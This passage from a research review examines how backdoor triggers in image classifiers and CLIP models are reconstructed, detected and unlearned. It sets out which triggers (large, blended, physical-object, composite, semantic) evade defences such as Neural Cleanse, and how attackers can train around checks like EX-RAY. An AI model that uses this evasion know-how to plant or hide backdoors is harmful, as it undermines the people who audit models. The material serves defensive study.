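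Xiang and colleagues then used Wang and colleagues' method to unlearn the reconstructed pattern for each detected pair. The average ASR fell to 11.2% or less in every multi-target setting, and from 91.2% to 7.2% with eight source classes. Accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 91.9% in the all-to-all models, and by less in the others. These figures cover only models in which UMD had detected the attack, but the same unlearning step can largely remove an all-to-all backdoor when the defender searches the right pairs.

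## What happens when the trigger is large, blended over the image, or a natural feature?

The search penalises every pixel that the mask covers, so it works best when the planted trigger is small. An attacker can instead use a larger patch or a faint change to the whole picture. The trigger can also be part of the scene, such as a pair of sunglasses or the colour of a car, in which case the defender may have no pattern to reconstruct.

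### How large can a patch be?

A larger patch helps the attacker because the target's mask may no longer be unusually small. Suppose the median mask in a model is 150 pixels and the scaled deviation is 30. The outlier test flags masks smaller than 90 pixels. A 4×4 trigger needs a mask of at most 16 pixels, so the test would flag it, but a 12×12 trigger could need as many as 144, which looks normal. The defence can still succeed if part of the larger trigger is enough to set off the backdoor, but this isn't guaranteed.

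Wang and colleagues tested white squares from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels as triggers in their traffic-sign model, which takes 32×32 images. The reconstructed mask grew with the planted square. Beyond 14×14, or 19% of the image, it was about as large as the masks of clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The detection limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face.

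They attribute the higher limit for YouTube Face to its number of classes. One pattern that makes 1,283 people look like the same person has to be large, so the clean masks are large and a big trigger can still stand out as smaller. Other factors must also matter, since the traffic-sign model has 43 classes and the digit model only 10, yet their limits are almost the same.

These tests measured only detection. Unlearning might still work against a 16×16 square trigger if the defender knew the target class. It worked in PubFig with a reconstruction that recovered less than a third of the planted square.

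### Faint changes to the whole image

A blended trigger mixes a fixed picture into the image at low strength, for example 10% picture and 90% original. This fits the stamping formula exactly, with m = 0.1 at every pixel and the picture as Δ. But over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the mask adds up to about 102, so the search penalises a barely visible picture about as heavily as an opaque 10×10 square.

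A sinusoidal trigger adds faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. If the wave shifts each pixel by at most 8% of the brightness range, the average shift is about 5%. Shifting mid-grey pixels by that much takes an average mask value of 0.1, so the mask values again total about 100. The match is only approximate because the wave adds the same amount to a pixel whatever its original value, whereas the stamping formula changes it by m·(Δ − x).

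Colour filters can be further from the stamping formula. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li et al., 2020) lists photo filters such as Nashville and Gotham among the possible triggers. Suppose a filter raises contrast by 20%, and the same pixel position has the value 0.2 in one photograph and 0.8 in another. The filter changes these values to 0.14 and 0.86, widening the gap between them from 0.6 to 0.72. The stamping formula cannot widen the gap, because it multiplies the gap by 1 − m, which is never more than 1.

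*InverTune* (2025), a defence for models like CLIP, claims more broadly that a mask and pattern can reconstruct even global transformations. That is possible for a blended picture, but for the contrast filter the search could at best find another pattern with the same effect on the model's output.

Even when the formula fits a blended trigger, the search may return a small opaque patch instead. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels whose effects on the target's score add up. At full opacity, 100 of them add 3 each and the other 900 add 1 each. A picture blended in at 10% then adds 0.1 × (300 + 900) = 120. If adding 60 is enough to change the label, 20 of the strongest pixels at full opacity can change it. Their mask has a size of 20, compared with 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for the blended picture. Because the search penalizes larger masks, it would return the patch.

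If unlearning removes the effect of those 20 pixels completely, the patch no longer does anything. But those pixels contributed only 6 of the blended picture's 120 points, so the planted trigger still adds 114. As with the four-pixel trigger, unlearning should work better in a real network than it does in this example.

Results vary widely across the tests described earlier. After a repair with a reconstructed trigger, the ASR was 33% for a blended picture in one of Zeng and colleagues' models and 76% for faint noise in Abdelraheem and colleagues' smaller CLIP model, but at most 2.60% for the image-wide stripes in *Isolate Trigger*. The benchmark's 99.76% for Blended doesn't show how well such a repair works, because Neural Cleanse apparently unlearned nothing there. The reconstructions in these tests were not necessarily small opaque patches, and for a sinusoidal trigger in CLIP, the reconstructed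 pattern even pointed to the wrong class.

### Real objects in front of the camera

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes face recognition backdoors that a person can trigger by wearing a particular pair of sunglasses or reading glasses. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues studied such triggers more systematically in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven everyday objects. For each object, they trained models with each volunteer in turn as the target, and 25% of the training images showed the object and were labeled with the target's name.

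Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers. A pair of earrings had an ASR of only 69% because the models relied little on anything outside the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR rose to 99%. The table shows the other six objects, with ASRs for one network architecture, VGG16. The last column gives the share of backdoored models in which Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor.

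| Object | ASR | Detected by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 60% |
| White tape | 98% | 30% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 10% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 0% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 0% |
| Bandana | 98% | 0% |

The tattoos are about as small as the earrings, yet Neural Cleanse never detected them, so size doesn't explain these results. Position may matter more, because a tattoo moves and turns with the head, while the stamping formula puts the pattern on the same pixels in every image. Wenger and colleagues also found that faces with and without the objects activate many of the same neurons. They suspect this is because the model already represents features of real objects. If so, a repair that weakens those neurons could also harm ordinary recognition.

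Removing suspicious training images didn't help much either. A method called Spectral Signatures found about 40% of the poisoned photographs, but retraining without those lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.

Wenger and colleagues found that models trained on photographs with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas reacted about as strongly to the real objects. A defender who guessed the object could therefore paste it onto clean faces, keep the correct names and unlearn the trigger without having to search for it. They tested only the attack, not this defense.

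Guessing the object is the harder part. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that ranks possible accessories, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The real trigger was among the top five in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. A defender who unlearned all five candidates would still miss the trigger about a quarter of the time.

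Pasted copies may also work less well outside face recognition. *BadDet+* (2026), which studies models that locate objects in a scene, cites earlier work in which backdoors trained with synthetic triggers carried over poorly to real traffic signs. The attack in *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug as the trigger and trains the model on it at many angles, sizes and positions. A defender would probably have to cover a similar range to unlearn the trigger.

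### Combinations of ordinary objects

In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) use a combination of two things the model already recognises as the trigger. One of their face recognisers names a third person whenever two particular people appear together. An object detector reports a traffic light when someone holds an umbrella overhead. Any pictures of the two people can activate the face recogniser's backdoor, so the triggered images share no fixed pattern of pixels.

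For CIFAR-10, they joined half of an airplane picture to half of a car picture and labelled the result "bird". At first, the model learned the seam between the halves instead of the combination of airplane and car. This let ABS detect the backdoor. ABS is a scanner that strongly activates individual neurons to find those that change the label, then searches for a patch or an image filter that activates them. It reconstructed a straight line that triggered the backdoor on every image it tried.

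Lin and colleagues then added images made from two pictures of the same class, with the correct label, so that a seam no longer indicated "bird". The planted trigger's ASR fell from 98.4% to 80.8%, but the best patch ABS could find now worked on only 22% of images, slightly fewer than in a clean model. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored model an anomaly index of 1.26 and the clean one 1.37. For traffic-sign models, the indices were 1.60 and 1.57. All four are below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse missed both backdoors. These results don't test unlearning.

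A small patch can hardly contain both an airplane and a car. The CIFAR-10 training also does not lead the model to classify a horse as a bird, so searching for a trigger that produces "bird" is difficult in much the same way as searching for one that works on only some source classes.

However, the defender has clean images of the classes that the attacker combined to make the trigger. Lin and colleagues suggest mixing random pairs of these images and recording the model's predictions. If the model often classifies both mixtures containing airplanes and mixtures containing cars as "bird", the combination of airplane and car is suspicious. This method detected all six backdoored models in their main CIFAR-10 comparison. But the defender has to mix the images much as the attacker did, and the method was too slow for the face recogniser, where it would have taken more than 11 hours. To unlearn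 the combination, the defender also has to decide the correct label for a picture that is half airplane and half car.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reports detecting the same airplane-and-car backdoor by looking for images that produce unusual activations for their class. The method flagged only "bird". It doesn't need to search for a trigger pattern, but the defender needs some images that contain the trigger. *CIS-BA* (2025) extends combination triggers by using the interaction between objects in a scene, and reports that the attack evades mainstream defences.

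### Features that are already in the image

A semantic trigger is a natural property of the input. An attacker can plant one without changing any pixels, for example by relabelling the green cars in the training set as frogs.

When the trigger is a natural feature, such as the green paint on a car, the defender has nothing to stamp on clean images. The model learned to respond to green cars, not to green patches on red cars or to green horses. To unlearn the trigger, the defender needs pictures of green cars labelled "car", and may not have any. Attackers choose rare features because relabelling the images that contain them hardly affects accuracy. A 5% sample of the CIFAR-10 training set contains about 250 cars, and if one car in 200 is green, more than a quarter of such samples contain no green cars. Even a defender who had a few would not know that the colour mattered.

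*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested existing defences on 14 models with semantic backdoors and 7 clean ones. The triggers included green cars, kangaroos on grass and an 8 on a blue background. Neural Cleanse identified none of the 14 target classes, judging 13 of the backdoored models clean and flagging the wrong class in the other. It also flagged three of the clean models. K-Arm, the faster pairwise search described earlier, judged seven of the backdoored models clean and named the wrong classes in the rest.

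The detection method SODA starts from the model's neurons instead of a trigger pattern. It raises the output of each neuron in the last hidden layer by a fixed amount and measures how much the score of every class changes. This works even for a neuron that is inactive on all the clean images, as one that responds to green cars may be. These changes form a profile of how strongly each class depends on each neuron. SODA correlates each class's profile with the average of the others and flags a class whose profile is unusually different. In the model that reads a blue-background 8 as a 3, the correlation was 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other classes.

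SODA then looks for the source class, which is 8 in this example. Clean 8s already produce an unusually high score for "3", probably because the shape of an 8 also contributes to the backdoor. SODA alters clean 8s until the model labels each one "3". It then fine-tunes the model on these altered images, labeled "8", along with ordinary clean images, and adjusts only the weights connected to the suspicious neurons.

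SODA found the right source and target classes in all 14 models and raised no false alarms. The average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to zero, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. So a defender can unlearn a semantic backdoor without an example of the trigger, although the procedure doesn't ensure that the altered images contain the trigger feature, such as a blue background.

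Some of the attack success rates (ASRs) of zero were measured on very few images. After the other repairs that Sun, Sun and colleagues tried, every ASR for the green-car models was a multiple of one seventh, which suggests they tested only about seven green cars. A backdoor that still worked on 20% of green cars would have an ASR of zero on seven cars about a fifth of the time.

Fine-tuning without reconstructing the trigger had mixed results on the same backdoors. NAD, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as its teacher, removed three of them completely but left an ASR above 50% in four others. Two of the three removals also lowered accuracy, by 10 and 17 percentage points.

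Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, found SODA much less reliable on another kind of semantic backdoor. They added pictures of things outside the model's task to the training data, such as those from a group of unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, and labeled them as one CIFAR-10 class. On 14 clean and 14 backdoored models with ordinary training, SODA classified about 54% correctly and K-Arm about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. SODA may have done badly because, unlike green cars, these triggers don't come from one of the model's own classes.

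Berta and colleagues detect the backdoor by training clean and backdoored reference models and checking whether the suspect model's outputs are unusually far from those of the clean reference models. With ordinary test images, the method classified 93% of the models correctly, and it classified all of them correctly when they also trained the models to resist small changes to the input. But the method requires the original clean training data and the exact training recipe, and it doesn't reconstruct a trigger to unlearn. They designed it for an authority checking whether a company that trains models is honest.

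They also noticed that the model often assigned unfamiliar pictures to the target class, not only those with the planted feature. The model had apparently learned a much broader trigger than the attacker intended, so weakening such a backdoor may not always require examples of the exact feature.

These failures are easy to miss in larger contests. Berta and colleagues point out that most of the triggers in the contests were patches and none were semantic. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds of the US programme. In two object-detection rounds, the best detectors scored 0.96 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

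### Would people notice the trigger?

Wang and colleagues answer the problem of large triggers by saying that people can generally see them more easily, although they allow that an attacker might find less obvious ones. This is a fair reply for a white square covering a quarter of a traffic sign, but it fails for a faint blended picture or wave, whose mask is large only because very small changes add up over many pixels.

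People can see a strong colour filter, but many ordinary photographs have one. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu et al., 2020) similarly uses reflections as triggers because they occur naturally, and reports high success rates on five datasets. Sunglasses and umbrellas are visible but don't look suspicious, and when the trigger is a green car, the image doesn't need to be altered. In many automated systems, nobody looks at the individual images anyway.

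Checking the training data is more promising, because a green car labelled "frog" is an obvious mistake. The attacks with everyday objects also had to poison 15% to 25% of the training images, so a reviewer has many chances to spot one. But a defender who has to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model usually doesn't have the training data.

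## When is the reconstructed pattern not the backdoor at all?

Ordinary training on clean data can leave a model with natural shortcuts, which are small patterns that send most images to one class. If the search returns one of these from a backdoored model, the defender unlearns a pattern the attacker didn't plant, and the planted trigger may keep working.

### How common are natural shortcuts?

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched 56 models downloaded from public collections. In VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the search found a patch of about 22×22 pixels that made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, whereas the trigger planted in a poisoned ImageNet model used for comparison covered 4.6%. If a single model had both patterns for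 the same target class, the size penalty in the search would favour the smaller, natural one.

They found 315 shortcuts in total, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse, which looks only for a fixed mask and pattern, found 24. Shortcuts also exist outside image models. In one film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

Tao and colleagues searched 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for natural counterparts of well-known backdoor attacks. They limited each pattern to the size and strength of the trigger in the corresponding attack, tried five or six target classes per model and kept the best result. The table shows the average share of test images classified as the target class.

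| Kind of change | Average success in clean models |
|---|---|
| Small patch | 88.31% |
| Small pattern made for each image, as in Input-Aware | 57.73% |
| Faint picture over the whole image, as in Blended | 86.39% |
| Faint noise that varies with the image, as in SSBA | 95.53% |
| Faint stripes, as in SIG | 68.65% |
| Photo filter | 67.99% |
| Slight bending, as in WaNet | 31.50% |
| Half of another picture, as in the composite attack | 99.95% |

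The last figure means little, since replacing half of a picture with part of an airplane would often make a person say "airplane" too. The others are more worrying for a defender. Reconstructed patches reach an average ASR of 88% on clean models, so a score that high is not strong evidence of a backdoor. Bending the image was the only method that rarely worked, which Tao and colleagues attribute to the very specific distortion of lines it involves.

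### Where do they come from?

Some shortcuts exist because two classes differ in only a few features. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows a 25×25 patch that makes a clean ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbird pictures as "junco", another small bird. The patch contains what look like a junco's eye and beak. In one of the US programme's contests, a clean model classified synthetic traffic signs, and two of its classes were blue octagons with different symbols in the middle. The search returned a small patch resembling the target class's symbol, so it had found a real difference between the two signs rather than a backdoor.

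Other shortcuts don't resemble anything a person would recognize. Researchers have long known about universal adversarial perturbations, single changes computed from the model that cause errors on almost any image. As originally defined, these must be nearly invisible and can lead to any wrong label, whereas a natural shortcut can be visible but must lead to one particular class.

The training data seems to matter more than the network. Tao and colleagues built patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the patterns still worked on more than 70% of the images, probably because the models had all learned the same superficial regularities from the same pictures.

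In the contest round with the octagons, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had shortcuts that were hard to tell from planted triggers. Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the 552. ABS, the scanner that starts from individual neurons, flagged more than 400 when allowed patterns of up to 3,200 pixels. The contest's planted triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a tighter limit would have reduced the false alarms but also missed some real backdoors.

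A backdoored model may also have a natural shortcut to the attacker's target class. If a scanner's search finds only that shortcut, the result still counts as a success in the scanner's detection rate, even though the search found neither the planted trigger nor anything that depends on it.

### Comparing the pattern with the difference between the classes

EX-RAY is an add-on that checks patterns returned by other scanners. It is based on the idea that a natural shortcut from class V to class T should use the features that distinguish V from T, while a planted trigger should use different features.

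To find the distinguishing features, Liu and colleagues swap neuron outputs between images. Let g(x) be the outputs of one layer for image x, and let h be the rest of the network, so that h(g(x)) is the model's prediction. For an image v from class V and an image t from class T, they look for the smallest mask M, with one value between 0 and 1 per neuron, for which

h((1 − M)·g(v) + M·g(t)) = T

h((1 − M)·g(t) + M·g(v)) = V

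Swapping only the outputs selected by the mask between the two images therefore swaps their labels too. The method requires both labels to change because a pattern can change an image's label from V to T either by hiding the features of V or by adding those of T.

They compute one mask from clean images of V and T, and another from clean images of V and the same images stamped with the reconstructed pattern. If the masks share more than 80% of the neurons in the smaller one, they classify the pattern as natural. For example, if the masks select 10 and 12 neurons and share 9, the pattern counts as natural, but if they share only 3, it counts as planted. A pattern also counts as natural if each mask can replace the other and still change the labels as required.

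The two masks mostly matched in the octagon model but had little in common in a backdoored model from the same round, where the planted trigger was a purple polygon. The table shows how the check changed ABS's results for polygon triggers in that round.

| | ABS alone | ABS with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Clean models flagged, of 552 | 218 | 19 |
| Backdoored models flagged, of 276 | 254 | 198 |

This is a large improvement for detecting backdoored models, but it is less useful for repairing them, because the check dismissed the evidence in 56 backdoored models, which would then keep their backdoors. In one of these models, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes differed mainly in whether their border was red or white. The check can also mistake a pattern from a clean model for a backdoor. When two classes are nearly identical, almost any disturbance can turn one into the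 other, so the pattern need not resemble the features that distinguish them.

An attacker who knows about the test can also train the model so that images with the trigger produce internal activations like those of genuine target images. Liu and colleagues tried this attack at increasing strengths. Their method still flagged the backdoored model every time, but at the highest strength that left a usable model, it also flagged 65% of clean models. The attack lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which might arouse suspicion.

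### Natural shortcuts are harder to unlearn

Liu and colleagues also unlearned both kinds of pattern, using Wang and colleagues' method on five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models. They repeated the unlearning until accuracy fell by a set amount, then searched again for the smallest pattern that still worked and measured its size. A larger pattern means the shortcut has become harder to exploit.

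The paper gives full results for one backdoored model and one clean model. In the backdoored model, the planted trigger turned class 1 into class 0, or cars into airplanes in CIFAR-10's standard numbering. In the clean model, the easiest change was from cat to dog. The table gives the size of the smallest working pattern.

| Model | Source and target class | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
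|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Car to airplane (planted) | 21 | 106 |
| Backdoored | Ship to airplane | 21 | 50 |
| Backdoored | Average over all 90 pairs | 55 | 95 |
| Clean | Cat to dog (natural) | 24 | 59 |

Unlearning made the planted shortcut harder to exploit than the average pair. The natural shortcut also became harder to exploit, but its value of 59 was still among the smallest in the clean model. Averaged over five models, the value rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. Unlearning the natural shortcuts also reduced accuracy more, by 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0 for the planted ones.

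A likely reason is that the model can ignore a planted trigger without losing anything useful, since no class depends on it. But to ignore a dog-like patch on a cat, the model has to give less weight to features it needs to recognise dogs.

The row for ships shows how easily the two kinds can be confused. Before the repair, the smallest pattern for turning ships into airplanes was the same size as the one for the planted pair. The small size was probably partly natural, because the ship-to-airplane pattern was only 29 in the clean model, the second smallest there. The planted trigger probably contributed too, since every other class had also become easy to turn into "airplane". A defender who picked the pair with the smallest pattern would have had to choose between cars and ships at random.

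The experiment suggests a rough test: a pattern that grows only a little during unlearning is probably natural. But ten models are too few to set a threshold, and the average over all pairs also rose from 55 to 95, so some growth happens whatever the defender unlearns. Liu and colleagues measured pattern sizes, not the planted trigger's ASR, and present the experiment only as a first indication.

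### "Television" or "banana"?

In one of their CLIP experiments, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed a pattern that made the model choose a class other than the backdoor's target. They had backdoored the smaller CLIP model so that faint sinusoidal stripes made it choose "banana". To reconstruct the trigger, they used DECREE, which needs no candidate class and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model represent all images in nearly the same way. The defender then stamps the patch on clean images to see which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the model chooses.

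The model consistently predicted "television". Abdelraheem and colleagues then tested the original, clean CLIP model on images stamped with the same patch, and it classified every one as "television". The patch exploited a bias that CLIP had before the attack.

To find the real target, they compared the scores the two models gave each class on the stamped images. The score for "banana" changed most between the clean and backdoored models, although neither model ranked that class first. The patch therefore did reveal something about the backdoor, but only through comparison with a clean model.

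With the patch and this comparison, gradient ascent lowered the planted trigger's ASR from 99.01% to 3.01%, and TBAR lowered it to 5.43%. The patch never made the model say "banana", but both methods use images labelled with that supposed target, and the label may explain much of the drop. Repeating the repair with a random patch and the label "banana" would show how much the reconstruction contributed. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean images with captions left similar ASRs, between 4.34% and 10.26% depending on the method, though with lower accuracy.

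The comparison required a clean version of the same model. Anyone can download a clean version of CLIP, but a company that has bought a custom classifier usually has no clean version of it.

Another control is to run the search itself on a clean model. Abdelraheem and colleagues did this for the other attacks and compared the sizes of the patches, measured as a share of the largest possible mask. The clean model needed a patch of 14.74%, while the backdoored ones needed 2.12% for a square patch trigger, 4.45% for faint noise and 9.23% for WaNet. The first two are much smaller than the clean model's patch, but the one for WaNet is almost two thirds as big, so without the control, a defender could hardly have known whether it was unusually small.

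### What happens after unlearning the wrong class?

Arazzi and Nocera measured the effect of unlearning the wrong class. Their method ranks the classes in two ways and keeps a short list of suspected target classes when the rankings disagree. They tested it on CIFAR-10 models backdoored with Narcissus, which leaves the labels of poisoned images correct. For a ResNet-18 model, the list contained the true target (class 2) and three other classes. Unlearning class 2 lowered the planted trigger's ASR by 54 percentage points, while unlearning any of the other three did not lower it.

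The decoy repairs had no effect on the backdoor because the model's response to the planted trigger didn't depend on the patterns reconstructed for those classes. In a VGG-19 model, both suspects on the list were decoys. Unlearning them still lowered the backdoor's ASR from 100% to 76.2%, perhaps because the extra training disturbed the backdoor.

Arazzi and Nocera use the comparison to choose among the suspects. They unlearn each one in turn and keep the repair that stops the attack. But testing whether the attack has stopped requires the planted trigger, and they assume the defender has no triggered images, so that defender could not measure the drop of 54 points.

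Unlearning every class would avoid the choice, and it worked in the traffic-sign model with 43 backdoors, but it did not work here. On ResNet-18, unlearning all ten classes removed the Narcissus backdoor but lowered accuracy by 22.1 percentage points. On VGG-19, it lowered accuracy by 13.4 points and left the ASR at 100%, even though the true target was among the ten. Arazzi and Nocera suggest that their small add-on to the weights lacked the capacity to suppress ten large patterns at once. Full fine-tuning might have done better.

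A single false alarm on a clean model does much less harm. Their method raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models, and unlearning the supposed trigger lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average and by 4.7 at most. So the main danger of a decoy is that the defender wrongly believes the model is safe.

### Removing the class before searching for the trigger

A defender can try to remove the natural shortcuts before searching for a pattern, instead of checking the pattern afterwards. Zhao, Li and Chen (2024) do this in *UMA* (unlearning-based model ablation). Here, "unlearning" means making a copy of the model forget an entire class, not a trigger.

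Suppose the suspect class is "4". A natural shortcut to "4" relies on features that the model uses to recognise 4s, so it should stop working in a copy that no longer recognises them. A planted white square doesn't look like a 4, and it should still work in that copy if the model learned to associate it with the label separately. Fewer natural patterns would then compete with the planted trigger in the search.

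Zhao and colleagues fine-tune the copy until real 4s score no higher for "4" than other digits usually do. During this fine-tuning, they keep the copy's outputs for the other digits close to the original model's and freeze the first 40% to 50% of the layers to avoid damaging a possible backdoor. They then search the copy for a mask and a pattern, and repeat the procedure for every class.

Some natural features survive this treatment, so they add a second check. They train a rough clean model from scratch on the available clean data and try the reconstructed pattern on it. If the pattern works on 30% or more of the images, they treat it as natural, because a model that was never trained on the planted trigger should not react to it. Transfer experiments by Tao and colleagues support this reasoning, though those experiments used patterns built to work on three models at once, which probably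 made them transfer better than a pattern built on one model would.

The table shows what each step contributed on CIFAR-10, averaged over five attacks with 50 backdoored and 50 clean models for each.

| Version | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the unaltered model | 24% | 45.2% |
| Search after removing the class | 24% | 7.6% |
| The same, with the transfer check | 6.4% | 14.8% |

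Removing the class reveals most of the hidden backdoors, and the transfer check removes most of the false alarms. But the transfer check, like EX-RAY, discards some real triggers. For the composite attack, whose trigger combines an airplane and a car, it raised the share of missed backdoors from 4% to 28%. A clean model has also learned to recognize airplanes and cars, so a pattern made of their features may well affect it.

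Zhao and colleagues also used 1,000 models from a 2022 contest whose organisers had kept the backdoored models as close as possible to clean ones. UMA scored 91%, Neural Cleanse 71.8% and the combination of ABS and EX-RAY 52.2%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The backdoor in these models was probably spread over many neurons. ABS relies on finding a few suspicious neurons, so it may have passed on few useful patterns for EX-RAY to check, which makes the 52.2% weak evidence about EX-RAY's own test.

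All of these figures concern detection. A pattern that UMA finds in the altered copy should depend less on natural features, so it might work better for unlearning the backdoor in the original model. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### Is it worth removing natural shortcuts anyway?

Tao and colleagues hold that unlearning a natural shortcut is never wasted, because an attacker can use it without poisoning anything. The patch for VGG16, for example, would serve an attacker about as well as a planted trigger. They argue that developers should remove such weaknesses as a routine part of training. In EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues had considered shortcuts between similar classes inevitable and thought that nobody should blame a model's creators for them. The two positions are closer than they sound, since all six EX-RAY researchers also worked on the later study with Tao.

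Natural backdoors can be partly removed, but unlearning one fixed pattern is not enough. Tao and colleagues used model hardening, which keeps generating new patterns during training and teaches the model to ignore them. In a CIFAR-10 model, hardening against patches cut the success rate of the best natural patch from 94.99% to 26.93%. Accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%, which is acceptable if someone might attack the model with patches. Methods designed for planted backdoors, such as fine-pruning and NAD, hardly affected the natural ones.

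The protection was also limited to similar kinds of change. A natural sunrise-style colour change still worked on 73.28% of images in the model hardened against patches, down from 89.87%. Hardening against such style changes reduced this to 35.83%, but patches still worked on 82.12%. Mixing in half of another picture worked on 100% of images before and after either kind of hardening.

So the reply is right that unlearning a natural shortcut can make a model safer, which is a reason to do it whether or not anyone suspects an attack. But the loss of that shortcut isn't evidence that the planted trigger has stopped working. In the ResNet-18 model, unlearning three decoys had no effect on the planted trigger.

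## Does a richer reconstruction close the gap?

Many of the failures so far come from the stamping formula, which cannot describe a bent image or most colour filters. Newer methods replace it with something more flexible and find working triggers in many models where Neural Cleanse finds nothing unusual. This closes only part of the gap, because a more flexible search also finds more patterns unrelated to the backdoor. Some of the methods have also never been tested to see whether the planted trigger still works after the repair.

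### Stamping something other than pixels

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern but apply them after converting the image into another form. The triggered image is

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ)

where φ converts the image and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula from Neural Cleanse. Other choices of φ allow other kinds of trigger. For example, if φ takes the logarithm of every pixel value, then m = 0.5 and Δ = 0 replace each value with its square root. No mask and pattern applied directly to the pixels could brighten an image in this way.

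The defender doesn't know which φ suits the attacker's trigger, so the search trains two neural networks, one for φ and one for its inverse. Applying φ and then its inverse must return nearly the same image, the mask may cover at most 10% of the converted image, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. The trigger also has to work whatever else the image contains. To enforce this, the search combines the neuron activations that the trigger affects most with the remaining activations from a different, clean image, and requires the model to classify the result as the target class. Without this last requirement, the average ASR of the reconstructed triggers fell from 94.25% to 64.56% on one architecture.

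FeatureRE, an earlier method by the same group, applies the mask and pattern inside the model. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues examined models backdoored with six attacks. Most triggered images produced similar values in a small group of neurons, whatever the images showed. Points that share some coordinates and vary freely in the others form a flat surface, which the researchers call a hyperplane.

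Let A(x) be the features of image x at the last convolutional layer, and let B be the rest of the model. FeatureRE minimises

ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·t))

where m now selects features instead of pixels and t holds the values they take when the trigger is present. The search can't choose t freely, because it might pick values that no image would produce. It also trains a network F that alters whole images, and t is the average of the selected features over the altered images. The altered images must stay close to the originals, their selected features must stay close to one another, and m may cover only about 5% of the features.

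UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked much better than Neural Cleanse's when the planted trigger did not fit the old formula. On a ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10, they had an ASR of 99.95% for WaNet and 94.57% for a photo filter, compared with 61.90% and 67.46% for Neural Cleanse. The difference was smaller for a blended picture (99.74% compared with 90.75%). But Wang, Mei and colleagues judge UNICORN by the ASR of the reconstructed trigger, not by the planted trigger's ASR after unlearning.

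### Separating the trigger from ordinary features

BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, begins with the features the model needs for its normal task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, describe its two steps. If g(x) denotes the features just before the final layer h, the defender first looks for the mask m that minimises

ℓ(y, h(m·g(x))) − ℓ(y, h((1 − m)·g(x)))

where y is the correct label. The features that m selects should be enough to classify clean images correctly, and the remaining features should lead to errors. The defender then trains a generator to alter images so that the selected features hardly change while the others change as much as possible. This needs no candidate target class, so it suits all-to-all attacks and saves time when there are many classes. By contrast, FeatureRE needed more than two hours per class on a 200-class ImageNet model, or over 400 hours in total.

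Xu and colleagues found that nothing in the first step limits the size of m, so the search can lower its objective by selecting nearly every feature. The remaining features then cause errors because they are almost empty, not because they carry the backdoor. In a model with a blended trigger, the mask values added up to 8,118 out of a possible 8,192. BTI-DBF detected none of 20 such models and only 5 of 20 with a patch trigger.

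A penalty on the mask size raised these numbers to 20 and 18, but the method's assumption still looked doubtful for such triggers. With the penalty, the selected features and the remaining ones classified clean images about equally well in the patch and blended models, so the mask had not separated ordinary features from backdoor features.

Isolate Trigger, the method by Sun and colleagues that moves images away from their own class, uses a clean model for the separation. It assumes that a model reacts most strongly to the features of the ordinary classes, less strongly to the trigger and least to noise, because attackers usually train the backdoor for far fewer epochs than the main task. The defender trains a reference model fₛ on the available clean data, changes one part of an image x at a time to get x', and calculates

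‖f(x) − f(x')‖ − ‖fₛ(x) − fₛ(x')‖

A high value means the suspect model f reacts to that location more than the clean model does. The trigger search then uses only locations with values in a middle range, which should exclude both ordinary features and noise.

When the trigger was stripes across the whole traffic-sign image, the reconstructed pattern caused errors on 82% of images, compared with 8% for Neural Cleanse. But the method also found a pattern with a 73.66% success rate in a clean traffic-sign model, so the 82% alone is weak evidence about the backdoor. Sun and colleagues regard the patterns in clean models as natural backdoors worth removing.

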